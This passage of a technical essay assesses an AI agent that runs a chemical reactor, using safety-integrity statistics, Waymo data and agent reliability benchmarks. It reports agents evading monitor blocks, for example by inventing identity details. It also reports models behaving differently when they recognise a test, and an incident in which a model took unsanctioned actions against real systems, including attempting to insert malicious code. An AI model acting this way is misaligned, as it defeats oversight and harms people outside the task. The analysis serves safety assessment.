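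False alarms matter more in a plant than these studies suggest, because dangerous commands are rare. Suppose the agent issues 100 commands in each of 156 batches a year, and two of the year's commands are dangerous. A monitor that wrongly stops 1% of harmless commands will raise about 156 false alarms a year. If it also catches 90% of the dangerous commands, operators will see about 87 false alarms for each real one. They may start to override the monitor, and each unnecessary stop upsets the process. IEC 61511 requires designers to set a maximum rate of unnecessary trips for every safety function, and a monitor needs a similar limit.

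Blocking a command doesn't necessarily make the task safe. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of customer-service agents in which monitors blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, partly because they found other unsafe ways to proceed, such as inventing a user's identity details to get past a check. In the reactor, an agent whose request for a faster feed is blocked might raise the jacket temperature instead.

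Repeated attempts also raise the chance that a dangerous action gets past the monitor. If the monitor catches 90% of dangerous attempts and the agent makes three independent attempts, there is a 27% chance that at least one gets through. The monitor should therefore hand control to the fallback after a serious violation instead of letting the agent try again.

### When the monitor shares the agent's mistakes

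A language model that checks another language model can read the same recipes and operator messages, but it may also misread them in the same way. Bensalem and colleagues point out that using one model in several layers can cause all those layers to fail at once. Using models from different companies helps only partly, because their training data overlap and they check the same plan.

Tests seeded with human-written errors can hide this problem. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of those errors, but half of the agent's real errors come from misunderstandings that the monitor shares. If it catches only 10% of those and 90% of the rest, its true detection rate is 50%. One dangerous command a year would then reach the trip, instead of the 0.2 estimated from the test. Seeding the test with the agent's own mistakes would reveal the difference.

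A shared source of information can have the same effect even if the models are very different. If a maintenance log wrongly lists the stirrer as running, both the agent and the monitor may approve the feed. The stirrer's speed sensor and interlock would stop the feed regardless of the log. Designers can use such checks wherever an instrument can measure the danger directly, and reserve a language-model monitor for problems that appear only in text, such as an operator's note that a drum has the wrong label.

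## Estimating a failure rate from tests and operation

The calculations for the trip and the monitor assumed that the reactor's agent issues two dangerous commands a year. The plant's owner has to replace that assumption with an estimate by running the agent in tests or in service and counting its dangerous errors. Even if the agent makes none, the length of the record limits how high the true rate is likely to be.

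### How long a clean record must be

Suppose the agent makes dangerous errors at a constant average rate, and one error does not make another more likely. The probability that it runs for a given time without an error is then:

probability of no failure = e^(−rate × hours)

An agent that only just exceeds the permitted rate could still have a lucky run. To keep the probability of such a run down to 5%, the record has to be long enough:

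hours needed = ln(20) ÷ target rate, or about 3 ÷ target rate

For demands, the formula is the same as for seeded errors, except that one minus the target failure probability replaces the detection rate. The table uses the highest failure frequency each SIL permits.

| SIL | Failure-free hours | In years of continuous operation | Failure-free demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300,000 | 34 | 29 |
| 2 | 3 million | 342 | 299 |
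| 3 | 30 million | 3,420 | 2,995 |
| 4 | 300 million | 34,200 | 29,956 |

As with the seeded tests, the 95% confidence these figures give is not a 95% chance that the agent meets the target. For 99% confidence, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.6, as in the tables in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015). An annex to IEC 61508 gives guidelines on this kind of calculation for existing software with an operating history.

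A record with one failure is still usable. The assessor then calculates how likely a bad agent would be to fail no more than once, and the 3 becomes 4.74. A SIL 1 claim would need 474,000 hours instead of 300,000. This assumes that nobody changes the agent after the failure. If the developers correct it, the new version has no record of its own.

For the reactor, the first row of the table matters most. An owner who wants to assume only 0.0876 dangerous failures a year, the lowest figure allowed for an ordinary controller, would need 34 years of operation on one reactor without a dangerous failure to support it by this method. The learned controller at Yokkaichi may have run for four years without one, but that would only show a rate below about 0.75 a year.

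Functions that act on demand are much easier to test. Engineers could test a pressure trip on 299 simulated demands in a few days, because they don't need to simulate the time between demands.

### Why testing alone cannot reach the highest levels

Two papers from 1993 explain why engineers cannot demonstrate very low software failure rates by testing. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a flight system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a ten-hour mission. On average, it would fail once in 10 billion hours. With 10,000 copies on test, the expected time to the first failure would be 114 years. A test that could reliably distinguish this system from one ten times worse would take 342 years.

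Even if developers fix faults as they appear and extrapolate the improvement, the test can still take too long. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed the first six bugs. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the flight requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

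Combining several independently written programs does not solve the problem either. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Three versions that each fail once in 10,000 hours might look extremely reliable as a group, but it could take more than 1,000 years of testing to discover that they share a rare fault.

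Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a different route. They considered an observer with no prior opinion about a program, who then sees it run without failure for some time:

probability of lasting a further period = past period ÷ (past period + further period)

After one year without failure, such an observer should give the program a 50% chance of lasting another year and only a 9% chance of lasting ten more. Someone who can test for only a thousand hours, but wants good odds of a million hours without failure, has to be almost that confident before the test begins.

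Littlewood and Strigini also found diminishing returns from fixing faults. In the testing of one command and control system, the average time between failures rose less than fourfold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the total test time rose nearly twelvefold. The faults that cause the most failures appear first. The rest are harder to find, and removing them improves reliability less. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse that fault could be.

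These arguments are strongest for SIL 3 and SIL 4 in continuous use, where the permitted failure rates are below 0.0000001 per hour. Butler and Finelli treat higher rates, including those for SIL 1 and SIL 2, as moderate. They accept that testing can work for slow systems. If the flight system received only one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected test time would fall to 1.3 years.

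Testing many copies has also become cheaper. Butler and Finelli thought that few projects could afford to test more than ten specimens of an expensive flight computer. A developer can now rent computers to run a thousand copies of a software agent, which together log 3 million hours in about four months. That is nominally enough for SIL 2, but the copies have to run on simulated reactors, so their record is only as reliable as the simulation.

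### Adding evidence from before the test

Bayesian inference can also use other evidence. An assessor starts with a probability distribution for the failure rate, based on the design and on experience with similar systems, and updates it with the test results. But few assessors can justify a complete starting distribution, and when failures are rare, its arbitrary details can determine the result.

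Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) requires the assessor to specify only part of a prior distribution. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), the assessor states how confident they are that the system has met a certain engineering goal, and gives a failure rate below which no such system could go. The method then uses the prior distribution least favourable to the safety claim among all those that fit these statements. It still assumes a constant failure rate and independent trials.

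If the test produces no failures, the least favourable distribution puts all the confidence exactly at the goal and all the doubt just above the limit. For 95% confidence in the claim, the amount of testing needed is:

amount needed = ln(19 × doubt ÷ confidence) ÷ (limit − goal)

Zhao and colleagues applied this to driverless cars. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had calculated in 2016 that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was as safe as human drivers. This figure comes from applying the rule of three to the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If an assessor is already 90% confident that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers, the formula used by Zhao and colleagues gives 69 million miles. If the assessor is only 10% confident, it gives 476 million, which is more than the rule of three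 gives.

The reduction in miles is less impressive than it looks, because an assessor who is 90% sure that the car is 100 times safer than a human must already be at least 90% sure that it is as safe as one. The 69 million miles only raise that confidence to 95%. CBI is therefore consistent with Littlewood and Strigini's argument that very strong claims need strong prior beliefs. It shows exactly how much the conclusion depends on the prior belief, and prevents the assessor from unintentionally adding optimistic assumptions.

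For the reactor, suppose the limit is 0.00001 dangerous errors per hour and the goal is a tenth of that. If prior evidence makes the owner 90% confident that the goal is met, the owner needs 83,000 hours without a dangerous error, instead of the 300,000 needed without that evidence. At 50% confidence, the owner needs 327,000 hours, so the prior evidence does not reduce the number of hours needed.

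Justifying 90% confidence in a language model seems very difficult. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing such confidence on simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional methods. The reactor's owner could follow this suggestion by making the claim about the agent, monitor and trip as a single system. The evidence would then support the plant's safety but would be of little use for estimating how often the agent errs.

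CBI has two other limits. First, failure-free testing, however long, cannot justify a claim of a lower failure rate than the original goal. Second, a single failure greatly increases the testing required. To show a rate of 0.412 deaths per 100 million miles after one death, the rule that divides 4.74 by the target rate requires 1.15 billion miles, while CBI with 90% prior confidence requires 3.88 billion. CBI requires more because it allows a sceptic to suppose that a car that met its goal would be almost perfect, which makes the death strong evidence that this car did not meet it.

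More recent work suggests that regaining confidence after a failure is even harder. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor that can either miss a danger or raise a false alarm. In one scenario, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one error. If the assessor takes the type of error into account, restoring 95% confidence requires about 10 trillion further correct decisions, roughly a thousand times as many as an analysis that ignores the type would require. If the assessor allows that a good monitor might never make that type of error, no number of further correct decisions is enough to restore that confidence.

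The reactor's records should therefore show whether each monitor error was a missed danger or a false alarm. With only a total error count, an assessor could rate the monitor better than the evidence supports, even when using a method designed to be cautious.

### What Waymo's record supports

Driverless taxis are the largest test of these methods on a learned system. Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports that they had 82% fewer crashes with injuries, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths, than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

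The injury result is based on a large number of crashes. Waymo's reported rate of 0.67 per million miles implies about 182 injury crashes, compared with about 1,023 expected from human drivers. Allowing only for chance variation, the reduction is between 79% and 85%. The more serious category contains only about three crashes, compared with 58 expected, so the range is wider, at roughly 85% to 99%.

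These figures also depend on the human benchmark. Waymo's researchers built it from police crash records and mileage data for passenger vehicles in the areas where Waymo operates, excluding freeways and giving more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. They also counted crashed vehicles instead of crashes. A police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles on average, so comparing Waymo's crashed vehicles with human crashes would have made human drivers look much safer than they are.

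The least certain step is the adjustment for injury crashes that people never report to the police, which the US government estimates are 32% of all injury crashes. Without the adjustment, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's reduction relative to it would still be about 74%.

The benchmark does not account for the time of day, and neither side of the comparison includes much snow. The benchmark also covers all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. The UN regulation requires a driverless car to match a competent and careful driver, which is a higher standard than the average driver. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) also say that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped.

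The result has some outside support. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Across four cities, Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers, but its rate in Austin was higher. Waymo's own figures show 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin. The studies cover different periods and kinds of crash, so both could be right.

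Waymo's record is much weaker evidence about deaths. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over 271.3 million miles. Even if nobody had died in a crash with a Waymo car, that distance would be just short of the 275 million miles needed to show that the cars' death rate matches that of human drivers. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it does not report them separately.

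The 95% fall in serious crashes makes a lower death rate plausible, as do Waymo's simulations of past fatal crashes in one Arizona city. In the simulations, its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had caused it, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. But an assessor who needs a death rate would have to assume that deaths fall along with serious injuries.

### The construction zones

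In 2026, Waymo's cars also repeatedly drove into closed freeway lanes. *Waymo is recalling almost 3,900 robotaxis for driving into freeway construction zones* (Jacobs) lists one incident on 11 April, five in Phoenix on 19 April and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. Some cars drove past signs saying the ramp was closed, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Waymo restricted freeway driving in such situations soon after the April incidents, and in June it approved a recall of 3,871 vehicles for a software update.

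In November, California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways because of a series of incidents in construction zones, and Waymo then stopped freeway service across the United States. On 19 November it filed two more recalls, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. One concerned closed freeway lanes and had no remedy yet. The other concerned police officers directing traffic by hand, and followed a collision in which something briefly hid the officer from the car. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recalls covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles.

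Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed lanes, so these incidents do not weaken its injury figures, but they do show gaps in what those figures cover. The benchmark excludes freeways, so the 82% reduction does not apply to the roads where the incidents took place. Crash counts also omit cases where a car drives at speed through a construction zone without hitting anyone.

The incidents also came in clusters: 13 of them happened on just three days. Every car runs much the same software, so one confusing road layout can mislead several of them within a few hours. A calculation that treats each mile as an independent trial would give such a day a probability close to zero.

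The recalls illustrate Littlewood and Strigini's warning about fixes. US investigators are examining whether a late-2025 update failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing stopped school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy. A developer's announcement of a fix is weak evidence until cars running the new version have encountered the same situation many times.

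### When test hours count

Ladkin and Littlewood list the conditions that a record must meet before an assessor can use the rule of three. The most demanding is that the software's future inputs must have the same distribution as the inputs in the record. They insist on "identical" distributions because one unusual input can invalidate the estimate. For example, some software enters a maintenance mode when it receives a particular combination of inputs. If the old site never sent that combination but the new site occasionally does, the software will fail regularly at the new site despite its excellent record.

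Developers may also be wrong about what the software depends on. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a program whose developers were sure it did not use GPS. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly.

The simulator determines which inputs the reactor's agent is tested on. Suppose the simulation never includes a drum with the wrong label, but the plant receives one every five years and the agent mishandles half of them. This alone would cause 0.1 dangerous errors a year, which exceeds the SIL 1 limit of 0.0876. The thousand copies could run for another ten years without revealing this failure.

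Repetition can also make the record look longer than it is. In 3 million hours, the copies would complete about 53,000 batches. If engineers had written 500 different situations, each would appear more than 100 times. The repeats would show how much the agent's behaviour varies in a familiar situation, but not how it behaves in a new one. Even if the 500 were a random sample of what the plant will meet, a result with no dangerous errors would only show that the agent fails in fewer than 0.6% of situations. At 156 batches a year, that still allows up to 0.93 dangerous errors a year, more than ten times the SIL 1 limit.

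To get below that limit, the agent would need to complete about 5,300 different batches without a failure. If it issues 100 commands per batch and needs ten seconds for each, one copy could finish in about two months, provided the simulated plant runs quickly between commands. The hard part is producing 5,300 situations that represent the plant's future, including its rare upsets and badly written messages. Most agent benchmarks have far fewer tasks, and those tasks don't come from the operation of a reactor.

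Each run must also start from the same state. Ladkin and Littlewood mention that Linux leaves part of its memory uncleared at start-up and uses the contents to generate random numbers, so one run can influence the next. The agent's notes have the same effect on a larger scale, since a misleading note after one batch could cause errors in the next twenty. The owner could erase the notes before every batch, or treat a whole series of batches as a single trial and have far fewer trials.

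Ladkin and Littlewood consider only deterministic programs, which would exclude most language models as people normally run them. This restriction seems stricter than the arithmetic requires, because if a model makes new random choices in every run, the probability of failure can still be constant and the runs independent.

Salako and Muhammad calculated that when an assessor is not certain that the trials are independent, confidence rises at first as the failure-free record grows, but eventually falls towards zero. A very long run without failure may mean only that the system has been in easy conditions that tend to persist. For example, an agent's clean record over a quiet summer is little evidence of how it will perform in winter.

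The last condition is that somebody notices every failure. If reviewers recognise only half of the agent's dangerous commands, the record must be twice as long to support the same claim. The owner should therefore log and review commands that caused no harm, including those that an interlock or the monitor blocked. Where the monitor intervened, the reviewers must work out what would have happened without it. Salako and Muhammad note that simulations can suggest an answer but may not settle it.

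### What an update does to the record

According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), tests support a reliability claim only if the developers ran them on the same version of the software that the claim covers. For an agent, the version includes the model, its written instructions, its tools and any notes it keeps. Strictly speaking, a change to any of these resets the test count to zero.

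That would make it nearly impossible to build up an in-service record. If a supplier updates the model every six months, one reactor runs for at most 4,380 hours on each version. The owner would need 69 reactors to collect the 300,000 hours for SIL 1 between updates. A contract that freezes the model version would help, but it would also leave known faults uncorrected.

Waymo combines the miles driven by all its software releases. This is reasonable for the stated purpose of its figures, which is to measure how the fleet has affected road safety so far. The combined miles do not show that the next release is safe, and Waymo uses a separate approval process and safety case to decide whether to deploy it.

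An assessor can reuse some of the evidence from the old version if there is good reason to think the new one is no worse. Zhao and colleagues worked out how strong that reason must be. Suppose version A has driven the 69 million miles without a failure from the earlier example, and the developers release version B.

| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Further clean miles that B needs |
|---|---|
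| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

With 80% confidence, version B needs more miles than version A did, because the calculation for A started from 90% confidence that the car had met its goal, while the calculation for B relies only on a comparison with A. If the developers can justify the same 90% confidence for B itself, they would do better to discard A's miles and start again.

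With the earlier reactor figures, the same formula gives about 24,000 further hours at 99% confidence and 219,000 at 80%. Even the smaller figure is nearly three years on one reactor.

It is difficult to justify 99% confidence in an update. One possible basis is the developer's record with earlier updates. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for someone who starts with no opinion about a process and then sees it succeed every time:

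expected chance of success next time = (successes + 1) ÷ (successes + 2)

After ten updates in a row that were each no worse than the version before, the expected chance that the next will also be no worse is 92%. Reaching 99% takes 98 such updates in a row. The formula also assumes that the updates are alike, so a record of small corrections would not support replacing the whole model.

Developers can also replay every recorded situation to the new version and compare its commands with those of the old version. This finds errors in situations that the old version handled well. The replay becomes less informative once the new version issues a different command, because the records don't show how the plant would have responded and a simulator has to supply the response.

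Evidence about the parts that did not change is easier to keep. The failure rates of the trip's valves and the cooling pumps do not depend on the agent's model. The monitor is a partial exception, because the developers have to repeat its seeded tests for the new agent.

The owner can also run the new version alongside the old one for some months, recording its commands but not carrying them out. This exposes the new version to real messages and faults without putting anyone at risk. But because the plant never responds to its commands, the trial cannot reveal mistakes that build up over several of the new version's actions. The owner would still have to give the new version control gradually, with the trip in place, and count its hours in control separately.

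## What agent reliability tests show an assessor

Few owners could collect the thousands of failure-free batches needed to support a claim of a low failure rate, but published test scores are much quicker to obtain. Most of these scores measure only how often an agent completes its tasks, though researchers have begun to measure dependability too, partly by borrowing ideas from functional safety. An assessor can use some of their methods, but none of the scores measures the rate of dangerous failures.

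### Twelve reliability metrics

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, define twelve metrics in four groups: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They use "safety" narrowly, to mean how often an agent breaks a rule and how much harm results. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, so the results don't cover the newest models.

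The researchers tested the agents on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. They used 165 GAIA questions that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. In τ-bench's airline tasks, the agent serves customers and can change bookings or issue refunds. The researchers used only 26 of these 50 tasks because an earlier study had found errors in the other 24. Each agent attempted each task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also tested each agent with reworded instructions, changed data formats and injected faults such as timeouts.

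Outcome consistency measures whether repeated runs of a task end the same way:

outcome consistency = (2 × share of runs that succeed − 1)²

A task scores 1 if the agent succeeds in all five runs, 0.36 if it succeeds in four and 0.04 if it succeeds in three. A task also scores 1 if the agent fails all five runs, because the agent has behaved consistently. The agent's score is the average over all tasks. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, an early version of the paper gave zero to every task with mixed results, so an assessor should check which version a quoted score comes from.

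The overall reliability score is the average of the consistency, predictability and robustness scores. Across the 15 agents, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, but overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved only slightly over two years in which accuracy improved greatly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

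Most agents handled faults and changed data formats well, but some did much worse when the researchers reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they can approach a task in more ways.

The agents' stated confidence was a poor guide to individual errors. The most accurate agent scored 0.54 on discrimination, the probability that an agent was more confident about a task it got right than about one it got wrong. Chance is 0.5, so a monitor that relied on this agent's confidence to find its mistakes would do little better than guessing.

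### Why safety stays out of the average

The safety score combines the frequency and the severity of broken rules:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a broken rule × average severity)

A language model reads the record of each run and rates the severity of any violation, which then counts as 0.25, 0.5 or 1. In Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, the agent broke a rule in 5.1% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.625, which gave it a safety score of 0.968. Despite this high score, an agent with the same violation rate running the reactor would break a rule in about eight of its 156 batches a year.

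Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because averaging would hide rare disasters. An agent that behaved safely 99% of the time and caused a catastrophe in the remaining 1% could still have an excellent average. They therefore treat any fall in the safety metrics separately, so that good scores elsewhere cannot offset it.

An assessor who looked only at the overall score could miss frequent rule violations. In Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, the agent completed 20.5% of its tasks and broke a rule in 64% of them, yet its overall reliability was 0.70. Much of that score came from getting the same results on each run and doing no worse when conditions changed.

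However, the safety score is itself an average. An agent that breaks a minor rule in 4% of tasks gets the same score, 0.99, as one that causes the most severe kind of harm in 1% of tasks. An assessor should therefore ask for the number of violations at each level of severity.

### How the metrics compare with an assessor's needs

| Metric | What it measures | Closest need in functional safety | What is left over |
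|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | Whether repeated runs end the same way | Repeatable behaviour | Repeated failure also scores well |
| Consistency of action types | Whether runs use the same mix of actions | Predictable behaviour | Order of actions |
| Consistency of action order | Whether runs follow the same sequence | Correct sequence of operations | Which changes of order are dangerous |
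| Resource consistency | Variation in time, cost and computing | Response within the time allowed | Worst-case response time |
| Fault robustness | Accuracy when tools fail | Fault-injection tests | Whether the plant reaches a safe state |
| Environment robustness | Accuracy when data formats change | Tests across operating conditions | Physical upsets and failed instruments |
| Prompt robustness | Accuracy with reworded instructions | Tests of varied inputs | Ambiguous or false messages |
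| Calibration | Whether confidence matches the success rate | Evidence for a monitor that uses confidence | Warning of individual errors |
| Discrimination | Whether confidence separates successes from failures | Error detection rate | Share of dangerous errors caught in time |
| Brier score | Accuracy of confidence as a forecast of success | Evidence for a monitor that uses confidence | Same as for calibration and discrimination |
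| Compliance | Share of tasks with no broken rule | Frequency of dangerous failures | Rate per hour or per demand |
| Harm severity | Average severity when a rule is broken | Consequences in the hazard analysis | Rare, extreme outcomes |

The order of actions matters a great deal in the reactor. Suppose the agent issues 100 commands in a batch. In one run it starts the stirrer and then the feed, and in another it reverses the two. Both runs contain the same actions, so they score a perfect 1 for consistency of action types. The order metric counts the edits needed to turn one sequence into the other. Two edits in 100 commands give a score of 0.98, although the second run could cause a runaway reaction. The assessor would learn more from checking that the stirrer is turning before the feed starts.

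Five runs per task are also too few to detect rare errors reliably. An agent that fails a task once in 50 attempts on average will still succeed in all five runs about 90% of the time and receive a perfect consistency score.

Rabanser and colleagues accept that their metrics do not replace a classical reliability figure. That figure requires a definition of failure, a known distribution of demands and fixed operating conditions, and they argue that general-purpose agents have none of these. The reactor's owner comes closer to meeting these requirements, because the hazard analysis defines dangerous commands, the plant's records describe many of the demands, and conventional limits restrict the operating conditions. The owner could therefore run the agent on a simulated reactor, use the same methods of repeating tasks, rewording messages and injecting faults, and count dangerous commands directly.

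The paper's comparison with SIL 4 is misleading. It gives the requirement as a dangerous failure probability below 0.00001, without stating whether this is per demand or per hour. If it is per demand, the limit is stricter than the SIL 4 band, which runs from 0.00001 to 0.0001. If it is per hour, the limit is 1,000 times looser than the highest rate SIL 4 permits and would only just reach SIL 1.

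### Succeeding every time

Benchmarks with repeated trials often report two scores. The first, written pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The second, pass^k, is the chance that all of them do. If an agent succeeds on 90% of independent runs, then:

pass@8 = 1 − 0.1⁸ = 99.999999%

pass^8 = 0.9⁸ = 43%

The first score is useful to a programmer who can try eight answers and keep the one that works, but the second is better suited to a plant because every batch has to be safe.

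The figure of 43% holds only if every task is equally difficult. An agent that always succeeds on nine tasks and always fails on the tenth also averages 90%, but its pass^8 is 90%. Engineers can find the tenth task in testing and avoid assigning it to the agent. They can't do this if the agent fails one run in ten on every task, because no single task accounts for the failures.

For the reactor, k would be the number of batches in a year, which is 156. To stay within 0.0876 dangerous failures a year, the agent would have to avoid a dangerous error in 99.94% of those batches. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan judge in *New Paper* that agents working alone in high-stakes settings need a similar level of accuracy, between 99.9% and 99.999%, before unreliability stops being a problem. The lower end would not be enough here, since 99.9% allows 0.156 failures a year if every failure is dangerous.

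Repeated trials matter even when an agent scores well on a single try. For example, an agent might answer 98% of a test's questions correctly the first time, but only 85% correctly every time when testers repeat and reword them.

If each question were a demand and each wrong answer a dangerous failure, the single-try error rate of 2% would fall within the SIL 1 band, which runs from 1% to 10% of demands. But the agent would not be dependable on 15% of the questions. That figure is above the band, though it is not a failure probability per demand, because an agent could fail the stricter test by getting one of several tries wrong. It would still show that an agent with a good single-try score may fail some of the time in many situations. Even the most accurate of the 15 agents that Princeton lists failed a fifth of its tasks, so none of them would be within the band.

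The comparison does not hold for an agent that controls the reactor all day, because the SIL 1 band for demands applies to functions that act no more than once a year, and this agent issues about 15,600 commands a year. At an error rate of 2%, 312 of those commands would be wrong. Even if only one in a thousand of these errors were dangerous, the agent would cause 0.31 dangerous failures a year, more than three times the SIL 1 limit.

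### Awarding SILs from benchmark scores

*HB-Eval* (Adam, 2026) proposes thresholds that link benchmark results to SILs. It reports 14,000 evaluations of 14 models on tasks in areas such as medicine, logistics and emergency response. In 80% of the trials, the test injected a fault, for example by corrupting the information given to the model. Each of the three tiers requires an agent to meet several criteria, including a minimum success rate. The last column below shows the highest probability of failure on demand that IEC 61508 allows.

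| Tier | Success rate required | Failures this allows | SIL suggested | Failures the SIL allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Above 60% | Almost 40% | Uncertified to SIL 1 | 10% for SIL 1 |
| 2 | Above 80% | Almost 20% | SIL 1 to 2 | 10% for SIL 1, 1% for SIL 2 |
| 3 | Above 95% | Almost 5% | SIL 2 to 3 | 1% for SIL 2, 0.1% for SIL 3 |

The mapping from tiers to SILs does not hold numerically. Each tier allows more failures than even the lowest SIL suggested for it, and the top tier allows 50 times as many as SIL 3.

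The top tier could match SIL 3 only if no more than one test failure in 50 corresponded to a dangerous failure in service, and the study does not measure that share. Most of the test failures may be harmless, and faults may be much rarer in service. Some models failed because they left out a required field, which conventional software can easily detect. Adam acknowledges that no hazard analysis connects the test scenarios to real hazards, and describes the mapping as guidance for a safety case. A SIL would also require evidence about how the developers built the system.

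The study's grades do not match its own thresholds. It places GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B in Tier 1, which requires a success rate above 60%, although their rates were 45.9% and 42.2%. It also reports a 91% probability that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's true success rate is above 80%, although the model succeeded in 79.5% of trials. With about 1,000 trials, the study's formula would give a probability of about a third. An assessor should recalculate such figures before relying on them.

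The test methods are more useful than the grades. Injecting two faults together reduced the success rate by 21.6 percentage points, so single-fault tests would have missed much of the problem. Many failed answers broke a limit the model had correctly stated. A fixed program outside the agent could enforce such limits.

Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, propose a certificate that approves, conditionally approves or rejects one version of an agent for stated actions, subject areas, rules and degree of autonomy, without using the SIL scale. This is closer to what an assessor needs, because a result for one set of permissions would not automatically carry over to another. The supporting tests are still incomplete. In a pilot in finance, insurance and healthcare, the scenarios their method generated covered only 48.3% of the relevant regulatory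 requirements.

### When the agent recognises a test

A test can predict how an agent will behave in service only if the agent behaves the same way during the test. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls it "evaluation awareness" when a model recognises a test and changes its behaviour as a result. An agent that does this could complete 300,000 hours in a simulator without an error and still have an unknown error rate at the plant.

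An incident in July 2026 shows how hard this makes the evidence to interpret. AISI was testing whether Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 could retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the tests deliberately allowed access to the open internet, with some safety filters turned off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In one run it tried to insert malicious code into a real software project.

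AISI and Anthropic later replayed the record of that run with several models. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's replays from a chosen point, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. Every replay started from a situation that had already led to an attack, so the 83% is not a failure rate for ordinary use.

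The two organisations disagreed about why the newer models did better. *Safe, as They See It* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic doubted that awareness of being tested explained the difference. AISI thought it was unclear whether the newer Anthropic models were better behaved or had recognised the test, because they mention being tested far more often.

A simple calculation shows how much awareness the second explanation would require. Suppose a model never attacks when it recognises a test, and otherwise attacks as often as Mythos 5 did:

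share of tests recognised = 1 − (0.13 ÷ 0.83) = 84%

A model that attacked in 13% of replays would have to recognise about 84% of them for awareness to explain the whole improvement from 83%. If it recognised half and attacked in none of those, its attack rate in the rest would be 26%, still far below 83%. For a model that never attacked, this calculation cannot rule out awareness as the full explanation, because the model might have recognised every replay. Counting how often a model mentions a test cannot rule it out either, because a model can recognise a test without saying so.

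An agent can also mistake real operation for a test. Kumari reports that AISI found Mythos 5 often justified its actions by treating real targets as simulated. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines four other cases in which Claude models entered real systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Anthropic first attributed the behaviour to a sincere belief that the targets were simulated. It later decided, according to Brinsa, that it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs, and it acknowledged that its pre-release audits had given no warning. An agent that has spent months on a simulated reactor might likewise dismiss a real alarm as part of an exercise.

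More realistic tests reduce the problem. AISI has built a test environment that imitates a coding agent's work inside an AI company, and models in it consider much less often whether they are being tested. The reactor's developers could similarly replay real plant records with their original typing errors, missing readings and irrelevant messages. They could also run each dangerous situation twice, once with obvious signs of a test and once without. If the agent issues dangerous commands more often when the signs are absent, its ordinary test results overstate its safety.

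Finding no difference would be weaker evidence, because the agent might recognise both versions as tests. Once the agent is in service, the owner can compare how often the monitor blocks its commands with how often it did so in tests of similar situations. A higher rate in service would be a reason to stop relying on the test results, whether the cause is that the agent recognised the tests or that the simulator was unrealistic. The evidence for the pressure trip would remain valid in either case, because the trip responds only to the pressure in the vessel.

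## Showing that the agent was built and checked systematically

When assessors certify conventional safety software, they rely mainly on records of how engineers built and checked it. Each record is meant to show that a certain kind of mistake is unlikely.

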